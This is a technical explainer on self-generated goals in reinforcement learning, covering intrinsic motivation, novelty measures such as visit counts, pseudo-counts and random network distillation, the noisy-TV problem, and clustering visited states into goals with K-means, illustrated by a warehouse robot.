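# Self-generated goals in reinforcement learning: how agents turn novel states into goals, and who sets their objectives

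## Background: rewards, goals and learning without an assigned task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to get a high numerical score. Normally a person decides what earns the score, and so decides what the program will learn to do. Some researchers build programs that start without an assigned task. These programs explore, choose situations they have encountered as goals, and practise reaching them. Such goals are called self-generated because the program produces them from its own experience. The work draws on machine learning and on developmental robotics, a field that builds robots to model how infants learn. The aim is for a program to learn many skills before anyone knows which of them will be useful.

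The agent is the learning program, and its environment is whatever it acts on. At each time step, the agent receives a state, which describes its current situation, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. For a warehouse robot, the state might be its position on the floor, and the actions might be short moves north, south, east or west. The reward might be 1 when it reaches a certain shelf and 0 at every other step. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, written $\pi(a|s)$ for the probability of action $a$ in state $s$.

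The agent adjusts its policy to raise the return it can expect, where the return is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the robot stands three moves from the shelf, the direct route has a return of $0.9^2 = 0.81$. From ten moves away, the return is $0.9^9$, about 0.39. Extra moves lower the return, so the robot learns to reach the shelf quickly, even though the reward has no term for speed.

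Researchers write a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process, $\{S, A, T, \rho_0, R\}$, which consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state, the distribution of starting states, and the reward function. Only $R$ specifies the objective, while the other elements describe the robot and its surroundings.

Barto (2012) argues in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that the objective does not have to come from outside the agent. In the usual diagram, a "critic" in the environment supplies the reward, but the "agent" in that diagram is only the component that learns from reward, not the entire robot. The critic can therefore be part of the robot's own controller. The mathematics requires a bounded function from states to numbers but does not specify where the function comes from, and every method for learning without an assigned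 task makes use of that freedom.

The reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising expected cumulative reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) identified the restrictive conditions under which this is true. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, recount an earlier proof that the usual kind of reward function, which depends only on the current state and action, cannot capture some ways of dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable.

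For example, suppose the robot alternates between two shelves and must put boxes of the same colour, either red or blue, on both. If the reward depends only on the present shelf and the present colour, each policy's return is the sum of one term for each shelf. The returns of red-red and blue-blue add up to the same total as those of red-blue and blue-red, so the two acceptable policies cannot both have higher returns than the two unacceptable ones. Adding the colour of the last box to the state solves this problem. Self-generated goals depend on the state description in the same way, because an agent can aim only at outcomes that its states distinguish.

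### What a goal is

A reward function for one shelf gives the robot one objective. To speak of many goals, and of an agent that produces them, one needs a goal to be an object the program can store and pass around. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a pair

$$g = (z_g, R_g),$$

where $z_g$ is a compact description of the goal and $R_g$ is a goal-achievement function, which measures whether, or how far, the agent has achieved it.

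For the robot, $z_g$ could be the shelf's coordinates, say (4, 2) in metres. The goal-achievement function could return 1 when the robot is within half a metre of that point and 0 otherwise. Or it could return minus the distance, so that a robot at (1, 6), five metres away, scores −5 and scores higher as it gets closer. Both functions fit the definition and use the same $z_g$. The description need not be a place. Colas and colleagues also list goals that consist of a target image, and goals in language such as "grow any blue object", where the goal-achievement function has to check whether a scene satisfies the sentence.

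Given such objects, one policy can serve many goals. A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal description as a second input, $\pi(a|s, z_g)$, so the same robot in the same spot turns left for one shelf and right for another. Colas and colleagues trace the idea of one agent with many goals to Leslie Kaelbling in 1993. A 2011 system called Horde kept a separate value function, an estimate of future return, for each goal, and in 2015 Tom Schaul and colleagues replaced the collection with a single neural network that takes the goal as input. Training a single network on some goals can help it with others. Neighbouring shelves, for example, need nearly the same route, so training on some of them helps with shelves the robot has never had as a goal. A textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), makes a similar point by contrasting such a policy with one that copies an expert, which stays tied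 to whatever the expert was rewarded for.

### Given goals, subgoals and self-generated goals

The goals may come from a person. In the standard version of the multi-goal problem, an engineer fixes the set of goals in advance and writes the reward function for each. A warehouse manager who types in a shelf number for a robot is choosing from such a set. The robot may learn to reach hundreds of shelves, but it doesn't decide which one to visit.

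An agent can also work out subgoals, which are steps towards an extrinsic reward (a reward from a task that someone else has defined). If the manager rewards only delivered parcels, and most deliveries pass through a certain doorway, the robot may do well to learn how to reach the doorway first. Kulkarni and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a two-level agent of this general type and point to earlier methods that find subgoals automatically, for instance by partitioning a graph. *Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Extremely Noisy Observations* (2018) describes the scheme as an upper policy $P(g|s)$ that picks a goal and a lower policy $P(a|s,g)$ that picks actions to reach it. The lower policy learns from an intrinsic reward, a score that the agent computes for itself, here for reaching the goal. The upper policy learns from the extrinsic reward.

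That arrangement causes much of the confusion. The agent picks its goals and rewards itself for reaching them, but those goals serve the task of delivering parcels. If the manager stopped rewarding deliveries, the upper level would have nothing to learn from. Intrinsic rewards for novelty often serve an assigned task in the same way. *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning* (Baldassarre, 2019) describes their use on tasks with sparse rewards, such as the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent that moves at random almost never scores. A bonus for unfamiliar states gets the agent far enough to find the points, which remain the objective.

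Self-generated goals in the strict sense arise where there is no extrinsic reward. Colas and colleagues model this by removing the reward function $R$ from the decision process, which leaves $\{S, A, T, \rho_0\}$. For example, when a warehouse is closed for the night and nobody has given its robot a task, the robot's program can turn places it has been into goals to reach again.

Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic if it selects its own goals, even if a person wrote both the list it selects from and the test of success. More advanced autotelic agents also learn how to describe goals, which goals are possible, and how to recognise that they have reached one. Calling either kind of agent autotelic does not settle whether its goals are its own.

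### Intrinsic motivation

Without an extrinsic reward, an agent needs another source of reward to learn from, and researchers borrowed the idea for one from psychology. Psychologists call motivation intrinsic when someone does something for the satisfaction of doing it rather than for a separate result. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, warn that intrinsic does not mean internal. In their example, a child who does homework to escape punishment has an external, extrinsic motive. A child who does it to get a dream job years later has an internal motive, but it is still extrinsic because the homework is a means to something else. Only a child who does it for fun is intrinsically motivated.

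The idea of fun doesn't help an engineer who needs a formula, so Oudeyer and Kaplan go back to the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who in the 1960s tied exploration to properties such as novelty, surprise and complexity. All of these come from comparing pieces of information with each other. Under the resulting definition, a reward is intrinsic if it depends on such comparisons and ignores what the signals mean. A reward for surprising readings from any sensor is therefore intrinsic, but a reward for a full battery is not, even though the robot measures the battery itself. Usage has since loosened. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda, requires only that the agent can compute the reward from what it observes during its lifetime. A novelty reward meets both definitions, while a battery reward would seem to meet only the second.

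Baldassarre instead distinguishes extrinsic from intrinsic motivations by their function. A robot's extrinsic motivations serve its user's goals directly, while its intrinsic ones produce knowledge and skills that may become useful later. An extrinsic motivation such as hunger returns after every meal, but curiosity about a particular object tends to fade permanently once the agent knows the object. The intrinsic reward for the same state therefore shrinks as the agent learns, which complicates learning because the agent is pursuing a reward that keeps changing.

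Oudeyer and Kaplan sort most intrinsic rewards into two families. Knowledge-based rewards concern how well the agent knows or predicts its world. In a simple version the agent predicts the next event, $\hat e_{t+1}$, observes the actual one, $e_{t+1}$, and earns a reward in proportion to its error:

$$r_t = C \, \lVert \hat e_{t+1} - e_{t+1} \rVert,$$

with $C$ a constant. A robot with this reward heads for corners where its camera shows something it failed to foresee. Baldassarre separates novelty from prediction within this family, and the difference is real: the hundredth toss of a coin is thoroughly familiar and no easier to predict than the first.

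Competence-based rewards concern control. The agent sets itself a goal $g$, tries to reach it, and measures how far it missed, $\ell(g)$. One version rewards improvement on the previous attempt:

$$r = C \, [\ell_{\text{previous}}(g) - \ell_{\text{latest}}(g)].$$

If the robot stopped 2 metres short of a shelf last time and 0.5 metres short this time, it earns 1.5 (with $C = 1$). If it stops 0.5 metres short again, it earns nothing. It also earns nothing for a shelf it has mastered or one behind a locked door, so the reward steers practice towards goals on which the robot is getting better.

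An agent can predict an event without being able to control it. A robot may forecast perfectly that the lift doors open on the hour, for example, but have no means of opening them. The knowledge-based and competence-based families also differ in whether they require goals. An agent with a knowledge-based reward can move from one surprise to the next without ever representing a goal, whereas competence has to be measured against one. Baldassarre sees a gap in competence-based rewards, which assume that goals exist even though an agent that learns on its own has to get them from somewhere. Novelty is one possible source, since an unfamiliar state can become a goal. Agents that turn novel states into goals thus draw on both families, using novelty to propose the goal and a measure of competence to train the agent to reach it.

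### From curiosity to autotelic agents

Barto identifies AM, a 1976 program by Douglas Lenat that used hand-written rules of "interestingness" to direct its search, as a precursor. Present methods trace back to Jürgen Schmidhuber. In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991), he rewarded an agent whenever its model of the world made a wrong prediction. As the model improved, the reward disappeared and the agent moved on, which was the "boredom" of the title.

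Schmidhuber identified a flaw in this scheme the same year. If part of the environment is random, the agent's predictions there never improve, so it stays there and collects reward for errors it can't learn from. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) therefore rewarded the change in the model's estimated reliability instead of the error itself. The method was tested in a two-dimensional world of 100 states, which responded to the agent partly at random and partly by fixed rules. The model's error on the rule-governed responses fell up to ten times faster than under random search, because the agent soon concentrated on states where it could still learn something. The world was tiny and random search is a weak baseline, but the distinction between error and improvement has lasted.

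Developmental roboticists took up the idea in the 2000s. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) presented Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, which rewards learning progress, defined as the recent fall in prediction error. But error can also fall without any learning, as when a robot stops trying to predict the motion of a leaf in the wind and turns to a blank wall. The method therefore groups similar situations into regions and compares errors only within a region.

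These agents sought out situations but did not set themselves goals. Oudeyer and Kaplan gave formulas for competence-based rewards and noted that hardly anyone had explored them. Goal exploration processes filled this gap. *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Portelas and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that build goals as scoring functions over a whole stretch of behaviour, choose among them, and reuse what they learn from one attempt to get better at others. The paper argues for doing without a final target because rewards for something like tool use are too rare or too misleading for a beginner to learn from. Easier goals that the learner sets itself can act as stepping stones.

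Colas and colleagues combined this work with goal-conditioned reinforcement learning and proposed the word "autotelic", from the Greek for self and end, for agents that represent, generate, pursue and master their own goals. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) calls building such agents a major open challenge.

An agent that turns novel states into goals repeats a cycle. It explores, stores the states it visits, scores them by novelty, and groups similar ones so that a single goal can stand for many states. It then selects a group as its goal and pursues it with a goal-conditioned policy, adding the new states it reaches to the store.

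## Novelty and how an agent measures it

Novelty is how unfamiliar a state is to an agent, given the states it has already encountered. A loading bay that is new to a warehouse robot on its first night is familiar by its fiftieth. To compute novelty, a program needs a record of past states and a rule for deciding whether the present state matches any of them. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the rule, and each of the common measures uses a different one.

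### Counting visits

The simplest record is a tally. If the agent has visited state $s$ a total of $n(s)$ times, the novelty of $s$ is

$$\nu(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}}.$$

The bonus for the $n$th visit to a state is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which gives 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues explain in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) that the uncertainty of an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the bonus tracks how wrong the agent may still be about a state. They also cite a 2009 proof that a bonus shrinking as fast as $1/n$ cannot guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent explores too little.

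Jaegle, Mehrpour and Rust (2019), in *Visual novelty, curiosity, and intrinsic reward in machine learning and the brain*, show where novelty enters the agent's calculations. The value of a state becomes

$$V(s) = \max_a \big[ R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] + \beta\, \nu(s) \big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\beta$ sets the weight of novelty against extrinsic reward. Since the value of the next state is part of the value of this one, the agent can head for an unfamiliar room that is many moves away. Without an extrinsic reward, $R$ is zero and only novelty is left.

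An exact count treats two states as the same only if their descriptions match completely. This works on a floor plan divided into one-metre squares, but camera images rarely repeat, so almost every state looks new. Jaegle and colleagues divide this problem into two parts. The agent has to recognise the same shelf from many angles, and it has to generalise between different places with shared features because there are too many to visit.

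Bellemare and colleagues replaced the tally with a density model, which assigns each state a probability based on the states seen so far. Let $\rho(s)$ be the model's present probability for $s$, and $\rho'(s)$ its probability after training on $s$ once more. If the model were simply counting, these would equal $\hat N/\hat n$ and $(\hat N+1)/(\hat n+1)$, where $\hat N$ is the count for $s$ and $\hat n$ the total. Solving the two equations gives the pseudo-count:

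$$\hat N(s) = \frac{\rho(s)\,(1-\rho'(s))}{\rho'(s)-\rho(s)}.$$

Suppose the robot has never entered a certain corner, but the model gives it a probability of 0.02 because it resembles other corners. If one visit would raise that probability to 0.03, the pseudo-count is $0.02 \times 0.97 / 0.01 = 1.94$. The robot treats the corner as if it had visited about twice, and the corner's novelty is 0.72. If a visit would raise the probability only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is 196 and the novelty is 0.07.

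Within 50 million frames, an agent with a pseudo-count bonus learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Pseudo-counts depend on a density model, which treats two states as alike to the extent that training it on one raises the probability of the other, so a poor density model gives poor novelty scores. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), a survey, adds that the method assumes visiting a state always raises its probability.

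### Distance and prediction error

An agent can also store the states themselves and measure how far the present one is from them. *ELEMENT* (2024) uses the distance to the nearest stored states, after a fixed neural network (an encoder) has turned each observation into a list of numbers. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, convert such distances back into something like a count. With $f(s)$ for the encoded state and $f_i$ for its $k$ nearest neighbours in memory, the reward is

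$$r(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i K(f(s), f_i)} + c}, \qquad K(x,y) = \frac{\epsilon}{d^2(x,y)/d_m^2 + \epsilon}.$$

Here $d$ is distance, $d_m^2$ is a running average of the squared distance to the $k$-th neighbour, and $c$ and $\epsilon$ are both 0.001. An exact match in memory adds 1 to the sum, while a state at the typical distance adds 0.001. Four exact matches therefore give a reward of about 0.5, as four visits do under counting.

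The encoder determines which states are close together. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues train theirs to predict, from two consecutive observations, which action the agent took between them. Passing pedestrians don't help with that prediction, so the encoder isn't trained to represent them. Two states then count as the same if they match in whatever the agent's actions immediately affect.

Random network distillation needs no stored states at all. In this method, from Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, one neural network $f$ has random weights that never change. A second network $\hat f$ trains on the states that the agent visits, and learns to reproduce the first network's output. The remaining error is the novelty:

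$$\nu(s) = \lVert \hat f(s) - f(s) \rVert^2.$$

The random outputs are arbitrary labels, and the copying network learns them only for states like the ones it has trained on. Burda and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. They trained the copying network mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples rose.

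A good enough learner might copy the random network perfectly on every state, and then no state would look new, but ordinary training did not generalise that far in the digit test. Agents rewarded only with the novelty bonus, not the game score, consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and one run found 21. Under this method, two states count as alike if training on one reduces the prediction error on the other. This depends on the networks and how their inputs are scaled, so it is hard to predict which states the agent will treat as alike.

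### Relative novelty

These measures score each state separately, which makes them poor at picking out a doorway. A robot may have used a doorway many times, so that the doorway itself is no longer new, although the room beyond it is still much less familiar than the room before it. Şimşek and Barto (2004), in *Using Relative Novelty to Identify Useful Temporal Abstractions in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore compare the two sides. They define the novelty of a set of states as $1/\sqrt{\bar n}$, where $\bar n$ is the mean number of visits to states in the set. The relative novelty of a state is the novelty of the states that follow it, including the state itself, divided by the novelty of the states that precede it:

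$$\text{RN}(s) = \frac{1/\sqrt{\bar n_{\text{after}}}}{1/\sqrt{\bar n_{\text{before}}}} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar n_{\text{before}}}{\bar n_{\text{after}}}}.$$

Suppose the robot has visited the states leading up to the door 100 times each, giving them a novelty of 0.1, and the doorway and the states beyond it 4 times each, giving them a novelty of 0.5. When the robot goes through the door, the doorway's relative novelty is $0.5/0.1 = 5$. When it comes back, the ratio is $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$, so the doorway's score can differ greatly between crossings. In the middle of the first room, the robot has visited the states on either side about equally often, so the ratio is close to 1.

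The counts have to cover only recent visits. Over several months the robot would visit both rooms thousands of times, and the ratio at the door would drift towards 1. Şimşek and Barto reset the counts periodically, for instance at the start of each episode (one run from a starting point until the environment resets).

Şimşek and Barto looked seven moves back and seven moves ahead, and began with a random walk through two rooms joined by a door. About 7.1% of the doorway's scores were above 2, compared with 0.56% of other states' scores. A single high score is weak evidence, so the program marks a state only if a large enough share of its scores is high. It marked the doorway in 25 of 30 runs, and 96% of all marked states were within two steps of it. This result was close to a best case because Şimşek and Barto had set the thresholds using data from the same two rooms.

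The method was less accurate in a building with six rooms, where 30% of the marked states were doorways and another 24% were one step from a doorway. In a simulated taxi task, 78% of the marked states were those where the taxi reached or picked up its passenger. Those events give access to new states, as a doorway does, so the idea also applies beyond physical space. Şimşek and Barto acknowledge setting the parameters by hand and that their definition works only for discrete states. Later methods use similar jumps in novelty to propose goals.

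### Surprise, learning progress and empowerment

Surprise is the agent's prediction error, the reward that Schmidhuber used first. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) defines it as $-\log p(\phi(s')|s,a)$, where $\phi(s')$ is an encoding of the next state. The lower the probability that the agent's model gave that state, the higher the reward. If the warehouse gains a new aisle that looks just like the forty old ones, the robot's position there is novel, but it predicts every view correctly and gets no surprise. A coin toss is no longer novel once the robot has seen it many times, but it still produces surprise because the robot can't predict the result.

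A situation can offer an agent plenty of learning progress but almost no novelty. For example, a robot may have pushed the same trolley 500 times and only now be getting better at predicting how it swings.

Bellemare and colleagues found that novelty and learning progress are closely connected when the agent is learning a density model. The model's improvement on a state, called the prediction gain, is $\log \rho' - \log \rho$, and the pseudo-count is approximately $1/(e^{\text{gain}} - 1)$. For the unvisited corner, $e^{\text{gain}}$ is $0.03/0.02 = 1.5$, which gives a pseudo-count of 2, close to the exact 1.94. This kind of novelty reflects progress in learning which states occur. The trolley involves progress in learning how one state leads to another, which a density model of single states does not capture.

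Empowerment measures how much control the agent has over its future states. When the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment grows with the number of different states the agent can reach in a fixed number of moves. A junction where six aisles meet gives the robot high empowerment even after a thousand visits, so a robot that maximised empowerment would wait there. If it maximised novelty instead, it would go into a cupboard it had never entered, even though the cupboard leads nowhere.

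### One episode or a whole lifetime

Novelty also depends on how far back the record goes. Lifelong novelty counts visits from every night, so if the robot always starts at its charging dock, the aisle beside the dock soon stops being novel, even though the robot must cross it to reach anywhere else. Episodic novelty uses a memory that is cleared each night, so the robot gets a reward the first time it enters the aisle that night and little for returning to it.

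Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues combine the two by multiplication:

$$r = r_{\text{episodic}} \cdot \min\{\max\{\alpha, 1\}, 5\}.$$

The factor $\alpha$ comes from random network distillation and equals 1 plus the number of standard deviations by which a state's error exceeds the average. The agent therefore receives three times the episodic reward for a state two standard deviations above average. Because the multiplier never falls below 1, the agent still receives the full episodic reward on its first visit in each episode to a state it has seen in many earlier episodes.

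Lifelong novelty did not always help. In the simplest version of their agent, adding it raised the average score in *Montezuma's Revenge* from 3,000 to 8,700. In *Pitfall!*, another Atari game, the average was 9,400 with it and 15,200 without it, although the scores without it varied widely over only three runs. They suggest that the game's on-screen timer may be partly responsible, because it makes every frame of a familiar room look different.

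### Noise that stays new for ever

A television showing random static is the standard hard case for curious agents. Burda and colleagues tested it in their large-scale study by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. The agent earned rewards for surprise and for reaching the last room. The television greatly slowed learning, although some agents still learned to reach the room consistently after long training.

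Novelty fails on static for a different reason. A screen of 10 by 10 dots, each black or white at random, has $2^{100}$ possible patterns, or about $10^{30}$. The robot will practically never see the same pattern twice, so an exact count gives every frame the maximum novelty of 1. If the screen showed only ten pictures, their novelty would soon fall. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports that agents that count states avoid noisy televisions in small grid worlds, perhaps because those televisions have few possible pictures.

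Random noise can still attract an agent that uses random network distillation, a method meant to solve this problem. The agent learns to predict the output of a fixed network, which always gives the same output for the same picture, so the output itself isn't random. But each picture of static can be unlike the ones in training, which makes its output hard to predict. In *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022), agents with this bonus explored a whole maze under some kinds of noise and did badly under another. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the agent carried a television through a 3D maze and could watch it at any time, and watching it produced the highest rewards.

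Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, measured how much exploration a novelty bonus wastes on noise. They built a maze of four rooms and, in one room, added a coordinate that changed at random at every step, which increased the number of distinguishable cells from 121 to 371. An agent with a novelty bonus from random network distillation visited 91% of the cells, while an agent with no bonus and a single goal set by the researchers visited 36%. The novelty agent also spent two to four times as much of each episode in the noisy room, but it still usually reached the goal, for which it received an extrinsic reward.

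The oldest remedy is to reward learning progress, as Schmidhuber did in 1991. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) trained one network to predict the next observation and another to predict how large the first network's error was before its latest update. The reward is the predicted earlier error minus the current error. They compared methods on a simulated car in a valley, dividing its positions and speeds into 100 bins and counting how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent could take an action that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers.

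| What the agent is rewarded for | Bins visited without noise | Bins visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Distance from remembered states | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Random network distillation error | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Surprise, using features that predict the agent's action | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress lost the least coverage when noise was added, but three other methods covered more without noise. Its lead over model disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain because results varied across the only five runs by more than the gap. The collapse in the last row may have occurred because those features keep what the agent's actions affect, and in this test the agent switched on the noise itself.

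### New states that differ only in irrelevant detail

Noise can also cover everything the agent sees. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues built a maze in which every piece of wall changed colour at random at each step. Agents that used random network distillation or an untrained encoder learned to avoid the walls, because touching one ended the episode. They could then move back and forth between two squares, because the changing colours made each step look new. An agent that used the encoder trained to guess actions learned to follow each branch of the maze to its end and then backtrack to the next.

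That encoder would be less useful if the agent controlled the irrelevant detail. In another test, Bastankhah and colleagues added a vertical dimension in which the agent could move freely, although the start and goal were both at height zero. The agent with random network distillation visited about 65% of the 1,331 cells, while the agent with the assigned goal visited about 40%. The encoder would keep height because the agent controls it.

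Height is irrelevant here only because the researchers put the goal on the ground. An agent with no assigned task has no reason to ignore height and might need it later. A designer who wants the agent to ignore certain differences has to build that into the state description or the novelty measure. The designer therefore influences which goals the agent can generate, even without choosing any of them.

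In software, the designer can define novelty by what a program does instead of how its screen looks. Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, did this for agents that use web applications by clicking and typing. They add up the lines, branches, statements and functions of the application's code that have run at least once:

$$C(t) = \text{lines}(t) + \text{branches}(t) + \text{statements}(t) + \text{functions}(t).$$

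An action gets a reward of 1 if it increases $C$ and 0 otherwise. Opening a shopping basket for the first time runs new code, but opening it again normally does not. Returning the browser to the start page does not reset $C$, so the agent can't get more reward by repeating the same actions.

Tian and colleagues had a general-purpose language model explore 86 applications, cut each episode off after the last action that ran new code, and trained a smaller model to imitate the shortened episodes. On ten applications not used in its training, the smaller model ran new code on an average of 20.7 of 50 steps. Two other small agents averaged 8.4 and 5.9. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, given its full history and a screenshot, averaged 20.9 but used about 22 times as many input tokens. The trained model got stuck in one shopping application, where it kept trying to click on items behind a pop-up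 window.

Under this measure, two screens are the same if they run the same code. An animated advertisement stops being novel once its code has run, however much the picture changes. Product pages also stop being novel after the first few, because a page for a medicine runs the same code as a page for a kettle.

### Forgotten frontiers

An agent rewarded for novelty can leave promising places unexplored even if it measures novelty perfectly. *Go-Explore* (2019) illustrates this with an agent that starts between two mazes. The agent explores part of the west maze, wanders by chance into the east maze, and explores all of it. It would still earn a reward for reaching the unexplored part of the west maze, but it no longer earns any on the way there, because that path is no longer novel. The agent doesn't remember where it stopped and has no incentive to go back.

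*First return, then explore* (2020) calls this detachment. An agent that needed the novelty bonus to find the edge of the unexplored area the first time will probably not find it again once the bonus is gone. The two mazes are hypothetical, and the paper presents detachment as a hypothesis about why earlier methods failed.

One partial remedy is a bonus that grows with the time since the agent's last visit to a state. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) traces it to Dyna-Q+, an agent from 1990. Such a bonus would eventually draw the agent back to the west maze, but also to every dead end it had explored. Episodic novelty also helps, because the path earns a reward again in each new episode.

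Go-Explore stores promising states, returns to one without exploring on the way, and then explores from there. Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2022) tested the last step in *First Go, then Post-Explore* by turning it on and off within the same algorithm. In grid mazes and simulated control tasks, agents reached more diverse states with it on. An agent that learns to return to a stored state has to treat that state as a goal.

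## Turning clusters of visited states into goals

If an agent treated every state in its memory as a goal, the list would be very long. A warehouse robot that records its position once a second has 28,800 entries after an eight-hour night, most of them nearly identical to others. Learning to reach one point in an aisle also teaches the robot most of what it needs to reach a point ten centimetres further on. Grouping similar states reduces the list to a few goals that are worth practising separately.

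The crudest way to group states is to draw a grid. *Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025) divides the agent's map into cells, uses the cells as candidate subgoals, and over time drops areas the agent cannot reach. A grid is easy to program, but the designer chooses where its lines go, and a cell can cover both sides of a wall. Clustering methods instead base the groups on the states the agent has visited.

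### K-means

K-means is a standard clustering method. It needs each state as a list of numbers and a value for K, the number of clusters, which someone has to choose in advance. It looks for K points, the centroids, that make the total squared distance between the states and their nearest centroids as small as possible:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{s \in C_k} \lVert s - c_k \rVert^2,$$

where $C_k$ is the set of states in cluster $k$ and $c_k$ is its centroid. The program begins with K guesses and repeats two steps. It assigns every state to the nearest centroid, then moves each centroid to the average of its states.

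Suppose the robot has stopped at six points along an aisle, at 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12 metres from the end, and K is 2. If the centroids start at 1 and 2, the point at 1 goes to the lower centroid and the other five go to the upper one, which moves to their average, 7.6. The points at 2 and 3 are now closer to the lower centroid, so they switch. The centroids move to 2 and 11, and no more points switch, so the program stops.

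Neither step can raise the total, so the procedure always settles. Unlucky starting guesses can still produce a poor grouping. The procedure also returns K clusters whether or not the states fall into K natural groups. With K = 3, it would have to split one of the two obvious groups in the aisle.

### Adding novelty to the clusters

K-means doesn't take novelty into account, so the program has to add it separately. Suppose a robot works in a warehouse with four square rooms, each made up of 25 one-metre squares. Its charging dock is in room A, and doors connect A to B, B to C and C to D. The program runs K-means with K = 4 on the list of squares the robot has entered, which puts a centroid in the middle of each room. It then scores each room with Şimşek and Barto's formula for the novelty of a set of states, $1/\sqrt{\bar n}$.

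| Room | Centroid (metres) | Average visits per square | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 3) | 400 | 0.05 |
| B | (9, 3) | 90 | 0.105 |
| C | (9, 9) | 9 | 0.33 |
| D | (3, 9) | 1 | 1 |

Scoring whole clusters this way keeps all four rooms as possible goals and marks room D as 20 times as novel as room A. But the average can hide squares the robot has barely visited. If the robot always crosses room C by the same path, it might have visited five squares 41 times each and the other twenty once each. The average would still be 9 and the novelty still 0.33. Averaging the novelty of the squares, instead of their visit counts, would give 0.83.

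Alternatively, the program can discard familiar states and cluster only the novel ones. If the robot has visited the squares within each room equally often, a cut-off of 0.2, or 25 visits, removes all the squares in rooms A and B. K-means with K = 4 then divides rooms C and D into smaller areas, so the robot gets finer goals there and none in the rooms it knows best. But a goal disappears once the robot has practised it enough, and anything that always looks new, such as television static, would fill the list of goals. *Goal Discovery with Causal Capacity for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also filters states before clustering, but it keeps those where the agent's choice of action most affects what happens next, such as entrances and junctions.

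A program can also keep outliers, states too unlike the rest to fit any cluster, as goals as well as the centroids. Suppose the robot once slipped through a hatch in room D and ended up 20 metres from the middle of the room. K-means would put that state in room D's cluster, where its only effect would be to shift the centroid by 0.77 metres. If the program removes the outlier before clustering, the place beyond the hatch becomes a goal and the centroid stays where it was.

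With any of these methods, the result can depend on whether the program clusters squares or visits. A memory with one entry per visit holds 10,000 entries from room A and 25 from room D. One centroid per room then gives a total squared distance of 50,000. Two centroids in room A, one in room B and one for rooms C and D together give about 36,000, which is better under the K-means formula. Room D, the most novel room in the warehouse, would lose its own goal because the robot has hardly been there.

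### Rafati and Noelle's algorithm

Rafati and Noelle (2018), in *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, combined outliers with K-means centroids. They started from the two-level agent of Kulkarni and colleagues, in which an upper policy picks a subgoal and a lower policy tries to reach it. In that design, a person had to list the candidate subgoals in advance. Rafati and Noelle wanted the agent to produce the list from its memory of recent transitions, each of which records a state, an action, a reward and the next state, $(s, a, r, s')$. Their procedure has four steps:

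1. Check each transition in memory to see whether it is an outlier.
2. If it is, add its next state $s'$ to the set of subgoals and delete the transition from memory.
3. Run K-means on the remaining transitions, starting from the centroids of the previous round.
4. Add the updated centroids to the set of subgoals.

An outlier might be a transition with an unusually large reward or an abrupt change of state, as when a game switches to a new screen. Transitions with large penalties are also outliers, but they make bad subgoals. Rafati and Noelle expected the upper policy to learn to avoid these bad subgoals, provided they did not greatly outnumber the others.

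The argument for using centroids as subgoals is that states in the same cluster should be worth about the same. If the reward is $r$ and the agent needs $T$ steps to reach it, the current state is worth roughly $\gamma^T r$. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 10 is worth 9.0 from 10 steps away and 8.7 from 14 steps away, so one subgoal can represent all the states in between with little loss. This holds only if states with similar descriptions are also a similar number of steps from the reward, which may not be true if there is a wall between them.

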